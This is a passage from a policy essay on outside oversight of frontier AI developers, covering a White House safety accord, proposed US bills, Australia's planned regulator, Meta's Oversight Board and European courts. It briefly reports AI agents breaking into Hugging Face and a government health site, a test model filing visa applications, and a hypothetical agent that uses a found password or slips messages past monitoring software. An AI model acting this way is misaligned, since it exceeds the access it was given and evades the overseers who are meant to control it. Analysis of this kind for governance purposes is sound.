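Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to handle AI policy. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should deal with the technology. The period ends in mid-February 2027. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. He and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run its working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building a system through which developers would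 warn the government early about hacks and other problems.

The Force's leaders told companies that late notification and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to a White House account of the October meeting, the Force discussed no new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that gave late notification or made inadequate corrections.

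On December 3 officials met the six companies again and set dates, which CNA (2026) took from a White House statement.

| Part of the accord | What the companies agreed on December 3 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for putting them in place | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal team | Form it | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one to monitor model safety | December 31, 2026 |
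| Minimum standards for internal controls | Have them in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Independent board committee | "Aim to" have it meet and review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

These dates make the accord more demanding than it was in September, because anyone can ask on January 1 whether a company has hired its auditor. Missing a date would embarrass a company, which could hardly have happened under the original text. The commitment on board review is weaker than the others, since a company only has to aim to hold a meeting.

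The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for the companies' controls are due. Until those standards are issued, an auditor would have only the accord's general wording and the company's own procedures to check against. The board committee is supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, so its first review can examine the company's plans but not much of its performance.

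### Who decides whether a company has complied

Under the accord, companies should ensure that their models don't access technical systems in unintended ways. For example, a developer might tell an agent to look for weaknesses in the developer's own network, and the agent might find a supplier's password and log in to the supplier's server. The developer's internal team could conclude that the access was not unintended, because the agent was doing roughly what it had been told to do. An outside auditor could disagree, because nobody had authorised the agent to enter the supplier's system.

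The auditor can take the matter to the board committee, which might well agree. Independent directors have some distance from the people who built the agent, and they can put pressure on a chief executive that an outside critic can't. But if they side with the internal team, the auditor has no further appeal under the accord. According to the White House statement, the committee's task is to review the company's own compliance. The company's reading therefore prevails, even though an outsider has examined the evidence.

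Clayton's working group could side with the auditor. It might publish its view or share it with officials who buy AI systems, and few companies would want either. But no known term of the accord makes the group's view final or entitles the group to see the auditor's report.

The signatures might carry more legal weight than the accord, because the FTC could treat a broken public promise of outside audits as deception. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the Force's four leaders, so he would hear about a broken promise early. But he would have to bring a case over an agreement that the president presented as self-policing. State attorneys general can bring deception cases under their own laws, and Lau and colleagues record that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. A company's lawyers would answer that the accord describes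 what companies should do, and that failing to meet an aim isn't deception.

The accord has six signatories, and developers that did not sign, including Microsoft and Amazon, have promised nothing under it. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. If audits are voluntary, the companies with the most to hide will probably decline them.

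### Evaluators inside the companies

In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. These promises go beyond the accord on access, because an evaluator who can see what employees see can notice things that nobody thought to show an auditor who visits once a year.

A contract can remove much of that advantage by limiting whom evaluators may talk to and what they may read, as OpenAI's November terms did. The evaluators' right to publish is just as important, because publication is the only pressure they can apply. However, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information.

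This leaves room for a dispute over what counts as confidential. Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitoring software fails to notice when agents send messages through a particular kind of file. Apollo wants to name the flaw so readers can judge its severity and other developers can look for it. OpenAI replies that naming it would teach the next model, or a hacker, how to avoid the software. Both reasons are good, though OpenAI's would also spare it some embarrassment. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions, which helps. Readers still can't tell which reason mattered more without seeing the missing passage, but a neutral person with access to both versions could.

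In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group of organisations called the companies' recent promises of transparency a step forward, but said they "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked Congress for mandatory, independent audits. Amodei seems to accept much of this. His November 30 outline for a law includes embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He also said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No outside body had the authority to order that delay or to stop Anthropic from shortening it.

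### Three bills in Congress

Three bills in progress by early December would replace this dependence on consent with legal requirements. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer are preparing the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The bills differ on who does the testing and what requirements a developer must meet.

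| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations |
| Who sets the standard? | The government sets binding safety standards | The Commerce regulator sets up the evaluations | There are no binding federal safety standards |
| How can the government stop a release? | The Commerce Secretary can block it | It can withhold the approval that every release needs | It can block a dangerous model |

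The most important difference between MONITOR and the others may be what happens when officials do nothing. MONITOR keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, so an understaffed regulator would delay releases. The same regulator would let models through under a law that only allows officials to block them. MONITOR is therefore safer if officials are slow, but it would also give them more power over a company they disliked, because they could hurt it by not processing its application.

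SAFE would give the government the most interpretive authority. Officials would write the standard, test the model and decide whether it had passed. The evaluators would test models before internal deployment, so a developer couldn't avoid testing by arguing that it had not released anything. Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. The government could require a developer to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

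Khan's analysis gives some support to SAFE's choice of government evaluators. She argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private profession of assessors. But she notes that the government lacks the model access, methods and staff. SAFE would provide the access by law, but Congress would still have to fund the methods and staff.

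SAFE's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. At the pace that Kalkar and colleagues cite, a leading laboratory would release about nine more models before then. The delay is at least partly practical, because standards and evaluators take time to prepare, and Khan warns against starting a regime before its tests exist. SAFE avoids the worst version of that danger by leaving state laws in force in the meantime. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, quotes her calling the act "a floor – not a ceiling".

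FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three, though its July version had serious penalties. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026) lists a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day, which the US Attorney General or participating state attorneys general could seek. A developer that left out a required safeguard for 90 days could therefore face a penalty of up to $90 million. Under SB 53, a court would first have to decide whether the same omission was one violation or ninety. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the July bill also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

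Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a system after an incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would face fines of up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so OpenAI could argue that the bill didn't apply to the event that prompted it.

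The bills borrow a good deal from voluntary practice. SAFE turns embedded evaluators into government staff, and MONITOR and FRONTIER require outside testing of the kind that developers already buy. This fits the idea that law follows practice. But agents breaking into other companies' computers probably did more to push Congress to act than two years of cooperative testing had.

### Australia's plan for a regulator

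Australia moved more directly from an incident to a proposed law. OpenAI's agents had got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for Medicare statistics. The government ordered a rapid review, called the incident unacceptable and said the disclosure had been inadequate. On November 10 it accepted the review's 18 recommendations and said it would legislate safety duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, with a new regulator to enforce them.

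According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), companies would have to maintain security throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation, and respond when the government updated its rules. The regulator could seek "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

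Under the White House accord, the company hires the auditor and its directors review the result. Under the Australian plan, a public body would enforce the duty, and a company could face a penalty even if its board thought it had complied. The Australian government can also update its rules without waiting for six competitors to agree.

So far, though, the government has only announced the plan, without a bill or a starting date. It hasn't decided which companies count as frontier developers, what makes a risk serious or what "rapidly" means. The law may settle these questions or leave them to the regulator, which will largely determine how much authority the regulator has to interpret the rules.

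It also hasn't decided whether to limit how officials can use what companies report. A parliamentary committee recommended expanding protections that would limit the use of voluntarily disclosed information against the company that provided it. A developer that fears a fine may report late or describe an incident vaguely, so some protection would probably bring more reports. If the protection were too broad, a company could report a serious breach promptly to keep its own account out of the case against it.

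Australia has no leading frontier developer to protect, which makes strict rules easier to pass. It also has less leverage for the same reason, because an American developer could give up Australian sales far more easily than American ones. The plan applies to companies that want to operate in the country. If a developer that sold nothing there ran an agent in California that broke into a server in Canberra, a regulator that relied mainly on control of market access would have trouble holding the developer accountable.

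## Meta's Oversight Board: a company gives outsiders the last word on some of its rules

A company can give outsiders authority over its rules without a government requiring it. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its decisions about what people may post. The Board began work in 2020. Meta has promised to obey the Board's orders to take down or restore posts unless doing so could break the law.

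### How Meta bound itself

Meta, then called Facebook, published the Board's charter in September 2019. The current version, from the Oversight Board (2023), lets the Board "interpret" Meta's content rules, request information, order Meta to allow or remove content, and explain its decisions publicly. The Board can also order Meta to keep or reverse a classification that led Meta to act on a post, such as a finding that the post is graphic enough to need a warning screen. It can advise Meta on its policies, and the charter gives it no other powers.

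Meta pays for the Board through a trust, which funds a separate company that employs the staff and signs contracts with the members. Meta put in $130 million at the start and later added $150 million. The Oversight Board described these contributions as irrevocable, meaning Meta can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling.

Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then picked the other members jointly with the company. Now the Board nominates new members and the trustees formally appoint them, but Meta appoints the trustees. Members can serve up to three terms of three years each. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a decision about content.

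Meta also can't amend the charter alone, because an amendment needs the agreement of Meta, a majority of the Board and a majority of the individual trustees. Under the bylaws (Oversight Board, 2025), two-thirds of the Board's members must consent before Meta removes a power that the bylaws give the Board.

A case decision settles what happens to a particular post, and Meta has seven days to carry it out. The Board usually adds recommendations about Meta's rules or how Meta enforces them. Meta must respond to these publicly within 60 days, but it can reject them. The charter sets no penalty for defying a binding decision and names no court to enforce such decisions. Meta's main reason to obey is that it would be breaking its promise publicly if it didn't.

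### A fake video of a Scottish councillor

In November 2025 a video on Facebook appeared to show a Labour councillor in Scotland accusing refugees of sexual violence, though she had never done so. TecnoAndroid's *Meta deve rimuovere il deepfake, l’Oversight Board ribalta la scelta* recounts that the councillor and another person reported the video for bullying. Meta's automated systems didn't prioritize the case for human review, and the video stayed up after an appeal.

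Meta reconsidered the case only after the other person took it to the Board. It concluded that the video broke no rule and didn't need a label saying AI had made it. It argued that none of its "trusted partners", outside organisations that alert it to harmful content, had flagged the video as misinformation. It also said the councillor wasn't a candidate in the coming election, few people had engaged with the video, and the video might be satire.

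The Board and Meta disagreed about how to apply the hate-speech rule. Meta thought the video accused only some refugees, while a majority of the Board thought it accused refugees as a whole, which the rule forbids. A minority considered the video an attack on the politician's supposed opinions and wanted a higher bar for removing political speech. The Board agreed with Meta that the video didn't break the bullying rule, because an elected official gets less protection than a private person.

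The majority's reading prevailed. Meta said after the September 2026 ruling that it would remove the video, according to Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026). The video had appeared about ten months earlier. The Board also made nine recommendations, all of which Meta was free to reject. The councillor's supporters could therefore get this video removed, but they couldn't make Meta change how it handles future videos.

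### Sending Trump's suspension back

The Board's best-known case came early. On January 7, 2021, the day after a crowd attacked the US Capitol, Facebook suspended President Trump's accounts indefinitely. It referred the decision to the Board two weeks later.

In May the Board upheld the suspension because Trump had broken Facebook's rule against praising people engaged in violence. But it rejected the indefinite length. Facebook's rules allowed the company to suspend an account for a fixed time or disable it permanently, and gave no criteria for ending an open-ended suspension. The Board told Facebook to choose a proportionate penalty within six months, using rules that also applied to other users. It accused the company of trying to avoid its responsibilities by imposing a vague penalty and asking the Board to resolve the matter.

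Facebook responded in June by setting Trump's suspension at two years and publishing a scale of penalties for public figures during unrest. It let him return in early 2023.

The ruling improved the Board's standing, because Facebook accepted criticism in the most prominent case it could have referred. The charter lets the Board order the company to allow or remove content, but doesn't mention sending a penalty back to the company with a deadline. Facebook accepted that remedy anyway, which would have made it harder to argue later that the Board lacked this power.

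The Board's influence over the outcome was still limited. Facebook chose the new penalty and later decided for itself that Trump could come back. It also declined to answer seven of the Board's 46 questions, including some about how its systems had affected the visibility of Trump's posts. The current bylaws let Meta refuse a request if it decides the information isn't reasonably required, or for legal, privacy, safety or technical reasons.

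### Precedent and human rights

Under the charter, earlier decisions are "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. If Meta suspended another politician indefinitely, the next panel would probably start from the Trump ruling, though it could decide differently. Earlier decisions have less effect on Meta's daily work. Meta promises to extend a decision to identical content in a parallel context, but only if it finds this technically and operationally feasible. It might therefore remove copies of the councillor video but leave up a new fake with slightly different words.

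Under the charter, the Board must also pay particular attention to human rights norms when it reviews content removals. Human rights treaties bind states, not companies, so Meta wouldn't normally have to follow them when it moderates posts. The Board regularly applies these norms. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes the Board as checking Meta's decisions against the company's policies, values and human rights commitments. In the Trump case, the Board relied on the principle that limits on speech must be clear and proportionate.

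Human rights norms give the Board a standard that Meta can't edit. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) value the norms for that reason in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. Both are members of the Board, so they have an interest in its reputation. But the norms don't let the Board repeal one of Meta's rules. The Board can interpret the rule, apply it to a post and recommend a different rule.

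### Who counts the results

By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Yoshino and Lemos. They say that, by the Board's count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

That percentage needs some care because an earlier figure, 74% of 317 recommendations, included recommendations that were still in progress and ones that Meta said described work it already did (Oversight Board, *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*). The Board does ask Meta for proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented (Oversight Board, *2024 Annual Report*, 2025).

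Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, reports that the company had responded to 326 Oversight Board recommendations by the end of 2025. An appendix from Meta sorts 89 of them by status, with 21 complete, 49 in progress, 17 long term and two receiving no further updates. The 89 presumably exclude many that Meta had closed in earlier reports.

In its first annual report, the Board said it had overturned Meta in 14 of 20 cases by the end of 2021. That 70% rate can't be applied to Meta's decisions as a whole, because the Board chooses which cases to hear and looks for difficult ones. The Board also counts as overturned some decisions that Meta had already reversed. For example, The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* reports that the Board overturned the removal of a Brazilian post that Meta had restored after the Board selected the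 case.

The LGBTQ+ advocacy group GLAAD welcomed that ruling but complained of a "repeated pattern" of suppressing such posts. Its criticism applies to the Board's work more generally, because the Board may correct a mistake on one post while Meta's systems repeat it on thousands of others.

### Meta can still change the rules, the scope and the money

In January 2025 Meta rewrote several of its major content policies. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. It also dropped bans on calling gay people mentally ill and women "household objects or property", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the old approach had produced too many mistakes and too much censorship.

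The Board couldn't block these changes. In April it criticised them and made 17 recommendations, while ruling on several cases. In two of these, it allowed posts about transgender people to stay up. According to NZ Herald's *Anti-trans posts pass muster under Meta’s new hate-speech rules*, the Board found that the posts broke neither the old rules nor the new ones, but a minority thought they would have broken the old ones. If the minority was right, the rule change altered the outcome without Meta having to overrule the Board. The article also reports that GLAAD condemned the ruling, while a lawyer for a conservative women's group said the posts weren't hate speech.

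Meta later asked the Board how to expand Community Notes to other countries. These user-written notes had replaced Meta's fact-checkers in the United States. *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Board advised leaving out some countries, such as those with repressive governments or armed conflict. The Board didn't tell Meta to stop the expansion, and Meta wouldn't have had to obey if it had, because the opinion was advisory.

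Meta also controls much of the Board's scope. The Board can't review content on WhatsApp or Messenger, private messages on Instagram, or items in Facebook's marketplace. Meta can widen this scope, and in June 2026 the Board issued its first ruling on a disabled account (MLex, *Meta’s account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight Board says*, 2026).

During Brazil's presidential election that October, President Lula's campaign accused Meta of suppressing his content on Instagram and WhatsApp to help his opponent. Meta blamed technical errors for the removal of some of his advertisements and denied favouring anyone. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that Brazil's top electoral court gave Meta 24 hours to prove it was treating both candidates equally. The next day the Board published a statement criticising "recurrent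 enforcement failures" in Brazil and the United States, but did not order Meta to do anything.

The trust's irrevocable money will also run out eventually. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding that year, planned further cuts, might stop paying after 2028 and was referring fewer cases. In May, Meta committed more money to keep the Board running through 2028. Co-chair Carozza welcomed the commitment in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that the amount is undisclosed. Meta can't use the trust to punish the Board for a past ruling, but it can decline to renew the Board's funding.

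The Board's defenders credit it with giving public reasons for decisions that Meta used to make in private. Its five-year review claimed gains in transparency and accountability, though Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reports that it also acknowledged frustrations. The claim about public reasons is convincing because anyone can read the decisions and see where Meta lost. It is harder to tell how much Meta's moderation has improved, since the Board and Meta supply most of the figures.

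### What would work for a safety framework

A frontier developer could set up a similar board to interpret its safety framework. Suppose the framework promises added safeguards before the "release" of a model with high cyber capability. The developer gives such a model to 3,000 of its staff without the safeguards, and an engineer thinks this counts as release.

The Oversight Board's usual timetable would be much too slow for an AI developer. The Board has up to 90 days to select a case and aims to decide it within another 90. Kalkar and colleagues cite a pace of one release every two months, so the developer could release three more models before getting an answer. The Board's expedited review takes at most 30 days, but Meta may act on its own view in the meantime.

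Letting the company act first is usually tolerable for posts, because Meta can restore one it wrongly removed. But a model could help someone break into a hospital's network before the board ruled, and if the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody could recall every copy. A safety framework would therefore need to halt disputed use by default until the board rules. Because a 30-day halt would take up half of a two-month release cycle, the board would also need a quick way to dismiss weak complaints.

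A similar board for AI developers would also need people who know enough to complain. A Facebook user can usually see that a post has disappeared, but few people outside a developer would know which model its staff were using. Employees and outside evaluators would need the right to bring cases, and employees would need protection when they did. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account.

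Secrecy would hinder a board less in interpreting the word "release" than in judging whether a model has high cyber capability. The board couldn't safely publish every detail of a hacking test, but it could explain, without revealing anything dangerous, that "release" includes internal use. Meta asks its Board for advisory opinions on policy. A developer could similarly ask a board what "release" means before training a model, and agree in advance to be bound by the answer.

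Human rights norms gave the Oversight Board an outside standard for judging Meta's penalties. No similarly established law sets how much hacking ability a model may have before its developer must add safeguards. A safety board would have to rely more on the developer's own written rules, so the power to amend them would matter more. The developer could agree that the old rules apply to any model already in training and that weakening them requires the board's consent. It would then be harder for the developer to escape its promises, but also to correct bad ones.

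Yoshino and Lemos recommend that an AI oversight body publish its reasons and have irrevocable funding, fixed terms and members who can be removed only for cause. Developers could copy these features fairly easily. Yoshino and Lemos also want standards that a company can't change for its "day-to-day convenience", and give Meta's community standards as one possible model. Meta's changes to those standards in January 2025 suggest that a developer's framework would need stronger protection than they have.

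### Anthropic's trust chooses directors

Anthropic instead gave outsiders the power to elect and remove some of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold this power through a special class of stock. Noah Feldman, the Harvard law professor who had proposed the Oversight Board to Facebook, helped design the trust.

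| | Oversight Board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Whose reading of the company's rules prevails? | The Board's, for the post it is reviewing | The company's, because the trust doesn't rule on disputes |
| What can the body do if the company disobeys? | Criticise it publicly | Replace the directors it elects |
| Who can override the body? | Meta can rewrite the rule for future posts | A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers |
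| How could it lose its role? | Meta could stop paying after 2028 | The same supermajority could take away its powers |

If an employee thought Anthropic had broken its safety framework, the trustees couldn't hear an appeal and issue a binding interpretation. They also couldn't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They could replace directors, and the new board could dismiss him, stop a model or strengthen the framework. That is potentially more power than the Oversight Board has over Meta, but replacing directors is a clumsy way to settle a dispute over the meaning of one word.

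The independence of Anthropic's trust has limits. Yoshino and Lemos criticise its one-year terms and unpublished governing agreement. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that, in the company's revised prospectus for its stock market listing, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the trust can still elect and remove a majority of directors. However, thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

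### No known equivalent at a frontier developer

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer is known to have given outsiders a binding say over what its safety framework means. OpenAI announced in 2024 that a safety committee could delay releases, but the committee's members also sat on the company's board, as PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator forms an “independent” safety board* points out. The outside evaluators now working with OpenAI can't overrule the company's interpretation of its framework.

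The Oversight Board would like to work with AI companies. In July 2026 it published a study of how ten AI models, including one from Meta, handled requests for political criticism. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the Board, and that the Board had no formal way to influence the companies whose models it tested. Even Meta, which develops frontier models, has given the Board authority over posts and accounts but not over its AI safety framework.

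## Two international courts: how one gained authority and the other lost it

Governments that create an international court, like Meta when it created the Oversight Board, appoint outsiders to judge their own conduct and keep some control over what happens to those outsiders later. The European Court of Justice, which now interprets the AI Act and the technical standards that support it, began with a modest role under a 1957 trade treaty and gained authority over the national law of every member state. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) gained authority faster but lost it in December 2019, when it had too few judges left to hear a case.

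### How the European Court gained its authority

In the Treaty of Rome (1957), six countries agreed to remove trade barriers between them and gave a court the job of interpreting the agreement. They didn't specify whether a private company could rely on the treaty in its own country's courts, or what a judge should do when a national statute contradicted the treaty. Under an ordinary treaty, a government that violated the terms usually answered only to the other governments.

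Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport company, imported a chemical from West Germany and paid 8% duty on it, although the rate had been 3% when the treaty took effect. European Sources Online explains that the company relied on a standstill clause, which barred member states from raising existing duties on each other's goods. A Dutch tribunal asked the Court whether a company could rely on the clause. The Dutch, Belgian and German governments argued against the company.

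The Court sided with the company in February 1963. The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963) describes the Community as a "new legal order" whose subjects include citizens as well as states. A person can therefore claim a treaty right before a national judge, a doctrine called direct effect. Any importer with money at stake could now sue a government in its own courts for raising a customs duty.

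A year later, the Court ruled that Community law takes precedence over national law when the two conflict. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer who had owned shares in a power company, refused to pay an electricity bill of 1,925 lire, then about $3, because he thought Italy had broken the treaty by nationalising the industry. The judge consulted both the Italian Constitutional Court and the European Court. The Italian court answered that the nationalisation statute prevailed because Italy had passed it after approving the treaty. The European Court disagreed. According to EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law*, it reasoned that the treaty, unlike ordinary international treaties, had created a legal system that formed part of the member states' own. No article of the treaty contained a rule of precedence, and none does today, but the member states acknowledged the doctrine in a declaration attached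 to the Lisbon Treaty of 2007.

The Court announced both doctrines in cases where obeying would cost a government almost nothing, so governments had little reason to start a constitutional fight. In the Dutch case, it left the national tribunal to decide whether the duty had really risen. Costa's case was over a $3 bill, and the Court held that several of the treaty articles he cited gave individuals no rights.

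The rulings would still have meant little if national judges had ignored them. Under what is now Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a judge who is unsure what EU law means can pause a case and ask the Court, and a country's highest courts normally must ask. The Court answers the question of law, and the national judge then decides the case. If the Court told a Dutch tribunal that the standstill clause protected importers, the tribunal could order a refund. Customs officials could then keep the money only by defying their own country's judges, which is much harder in a democracy than ignoring judges in Luxembourg.

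National judges also stood to gain, because a junior judge who disagreed with higher courts could refer a question to the Court and rely on its answer. The Court received its first reference in 1961 and now gets more than 500 in a typical year. Higher courts were slower to accept the precedence of Community law. Italy's Constitutional Court didn't let ordinary judges set aside Italian statutes that conflicted with it until 1984, and France's top administrative court didn't give it precedence over later French statutes until 1989.

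*Costa v Enel judgment* (Mańko, 2024) describes precedence and direct effect as part of the constitutional core of EU law. *The transnational politics of judicialization* (Vauchez, 2010) counts the two judgments that declared these principles among Europe's "foundational myths" and says the court-centred model that grew up around them was rather unlikely at the time. According to *Revolutionizing European law*, historians prefer the term "constitutional practice", which leaves open how far the attempt to turn the treaties into a constitution succeeded. Their caution is sensible, because in 1964 the Court had only claimed precedence, and it needed other judges to accept that claim over the next 25 years.

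It did most of this before it could fine member states, which gave it that power in 1993. It first used the power in 2000, against Greece over a waste dump in Crete. In 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges, and the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds.

### Germany's conditions

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted the precedence of Community law only conditionally. In a 1974 case, an exporter had lost a deposit on a maize licence and argued that the Community's deposit rules violated its rights under the German constitution. The judges upheld the rules but said they would keep checking Community law against German basic rights as long as ("solange") the Community had no comparable list of rights.

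The European Court developed its own case law on fundamental rights, as its critics had asked, and this helped it win acceptance. In 1986 the German court reversed its earlier condition, saying it would refrain from such checks as long as the European Court protected rights adequately. Lawyers call the two German judgments *Solange I* and *Solange II*.

The German court separately reserved the right to reject EU acts that exceed the powers Germany has transferred to the EU. In 2010 it promised to intervene only over a manifest and serious breach, and only after the European Court had a chance to rule. It first used this power against the European Court on May 5, 2020. The European Central Bank had bought more than €2 trillion of public-sector bonds, and the European Court had upheld the programme in 2018. The German judges thought the European Court had barely examined whether side effects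 on people such as savers and tenants were proportionate to the bank's aims. They called its reasoning "simply not comprehensible" and declared that its judgment didn't bind Germany. The German central bank would have to stop buying the bonds after three months unless the European Central Bank showed that it had weighed these effects.

The European Central Bank released documents to the German government and parliament, which declared themselves satisfied, and the German central bank never stopped buying bonds. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them that December, after the German government had formally recognised the precedence of EU law and promised to do what it could to avoid a repetition. That promise is weaker than it sounds, because a government can't control how independent judges will rule. The European Court's reading prevailed in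 practice, but a respected national court had declared one of the European Court's judgments void in Germany. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal went further in October 2021, holding that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution.

### When governments can override a court

Governments that dislike a ruling can also try to change the rule the court interpreted. Political scientists have a simple model of when they will succeed. Suppose three governments disagree about how strictly to read a pollution rule and, on a scale from 0 to 10, prefer levels of 2, 5 and 9. The court picks a level, and the governments can replace it with any other if enough of them agree.

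If changing the court's ruling requires unanimity, any ruling from 2 to 9 is safe. For example, if the court rules at 7, the government at 9 vetoes anything lower, and the governments at 2 and 5 veto anything higher. A ruling at 10 isn't safe, because all three governments prefer 9. If a majority can change the ruling, only a ruling at 5 is safe. The governments at 2 and 5 would replace a ruling at 7 with 5, and the governments at 5 and 9 would replace a ruling at 3 with 5.

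Most EU laws fall between these cases. The governments vote by qualified majority, which usually means 55% of the member states with 65% of the population, and the European Parliament normally has to agree too. If we add a parliament that prefers level 7 to the example, the court can choose any reading between 5 and 7 without lawmakers overturning it, because the parliament would oppose a move down and two governments would oppose a move up.

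| Who must agree to change the reading | Safe readings | A ruling at level 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Any two governments | 5 | Falls |
| Any two governments and a parliament at 7 | 5 to 7 | Falls |
| All three governments | 2 to 9 | Stands |

*Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* analyzes the unanimity case with more than one policy dimension and calls the set of safe readings the core. Judges who prefer a reading outside the core have to settle for one inside it, so a court that wanted level 1 would rule 2 under unanimity. Courts have more freedom when interpreting a constitution than a statute, because a constitution usually takes more people to amend. In the EU, the treaties serve as the constitution. Parliament and two governments could rewrite a directive that the Court had interpreted at level 8, but they would need the third government to rewrite the treaty.

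The model assumes that strictness lies on a single scale in the three-government example, that each government likes a reading less the further it is from its preferred level, and that the judges know all these preferences. It also assumes that governments can legislate without effort or expense, that they obey a ruling until they change it, and that judges care about the resulting policy.

The answer depends on these assumptions. If a new law takes three years to negotiate, a ruling at 6 may survive even under majority voting, because moving the rule to 5 isn't worth the trouble. Judges who simply follow the best legal argument may rule at 10 and accept the consequences. The model also omits everything governments can do to a court besides changing the rule. They can disobey the court, narrow the cases it may hear, cut its budget or refuse to appoint its judges.

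### Whether governments influence the European Court

Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008), in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, examined whether the Court adjusts its rulings to avoid being overridden or disobeyed. Their data covered 3,176 legal questions the Court answered in rulings between 1987 and 1997. Governments may send the Court written observations on a case even when they aren't parties to it, and these show which side each government supports. Carrubba and colleagues weighted the observations by each government's votes in the Council, where the member states vote on EU laws, and estimated whether the Court ruled more often for the side with more weighted support.

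Carrubba and colleagues found that governments' preferences had a "systematic and substantively important impact" on the Court's rulings. The Court might have been responding to pressure from governments, or governments might have supported the side with the better legal argument, in which case the Court would agree with them anyway. To separate the two explanations, they took account of the opinion of the Advocate General, an independent adviser who proposes an answer in each case. This is a reasonable check, although an Advocate General may also pay attention to what governments want.

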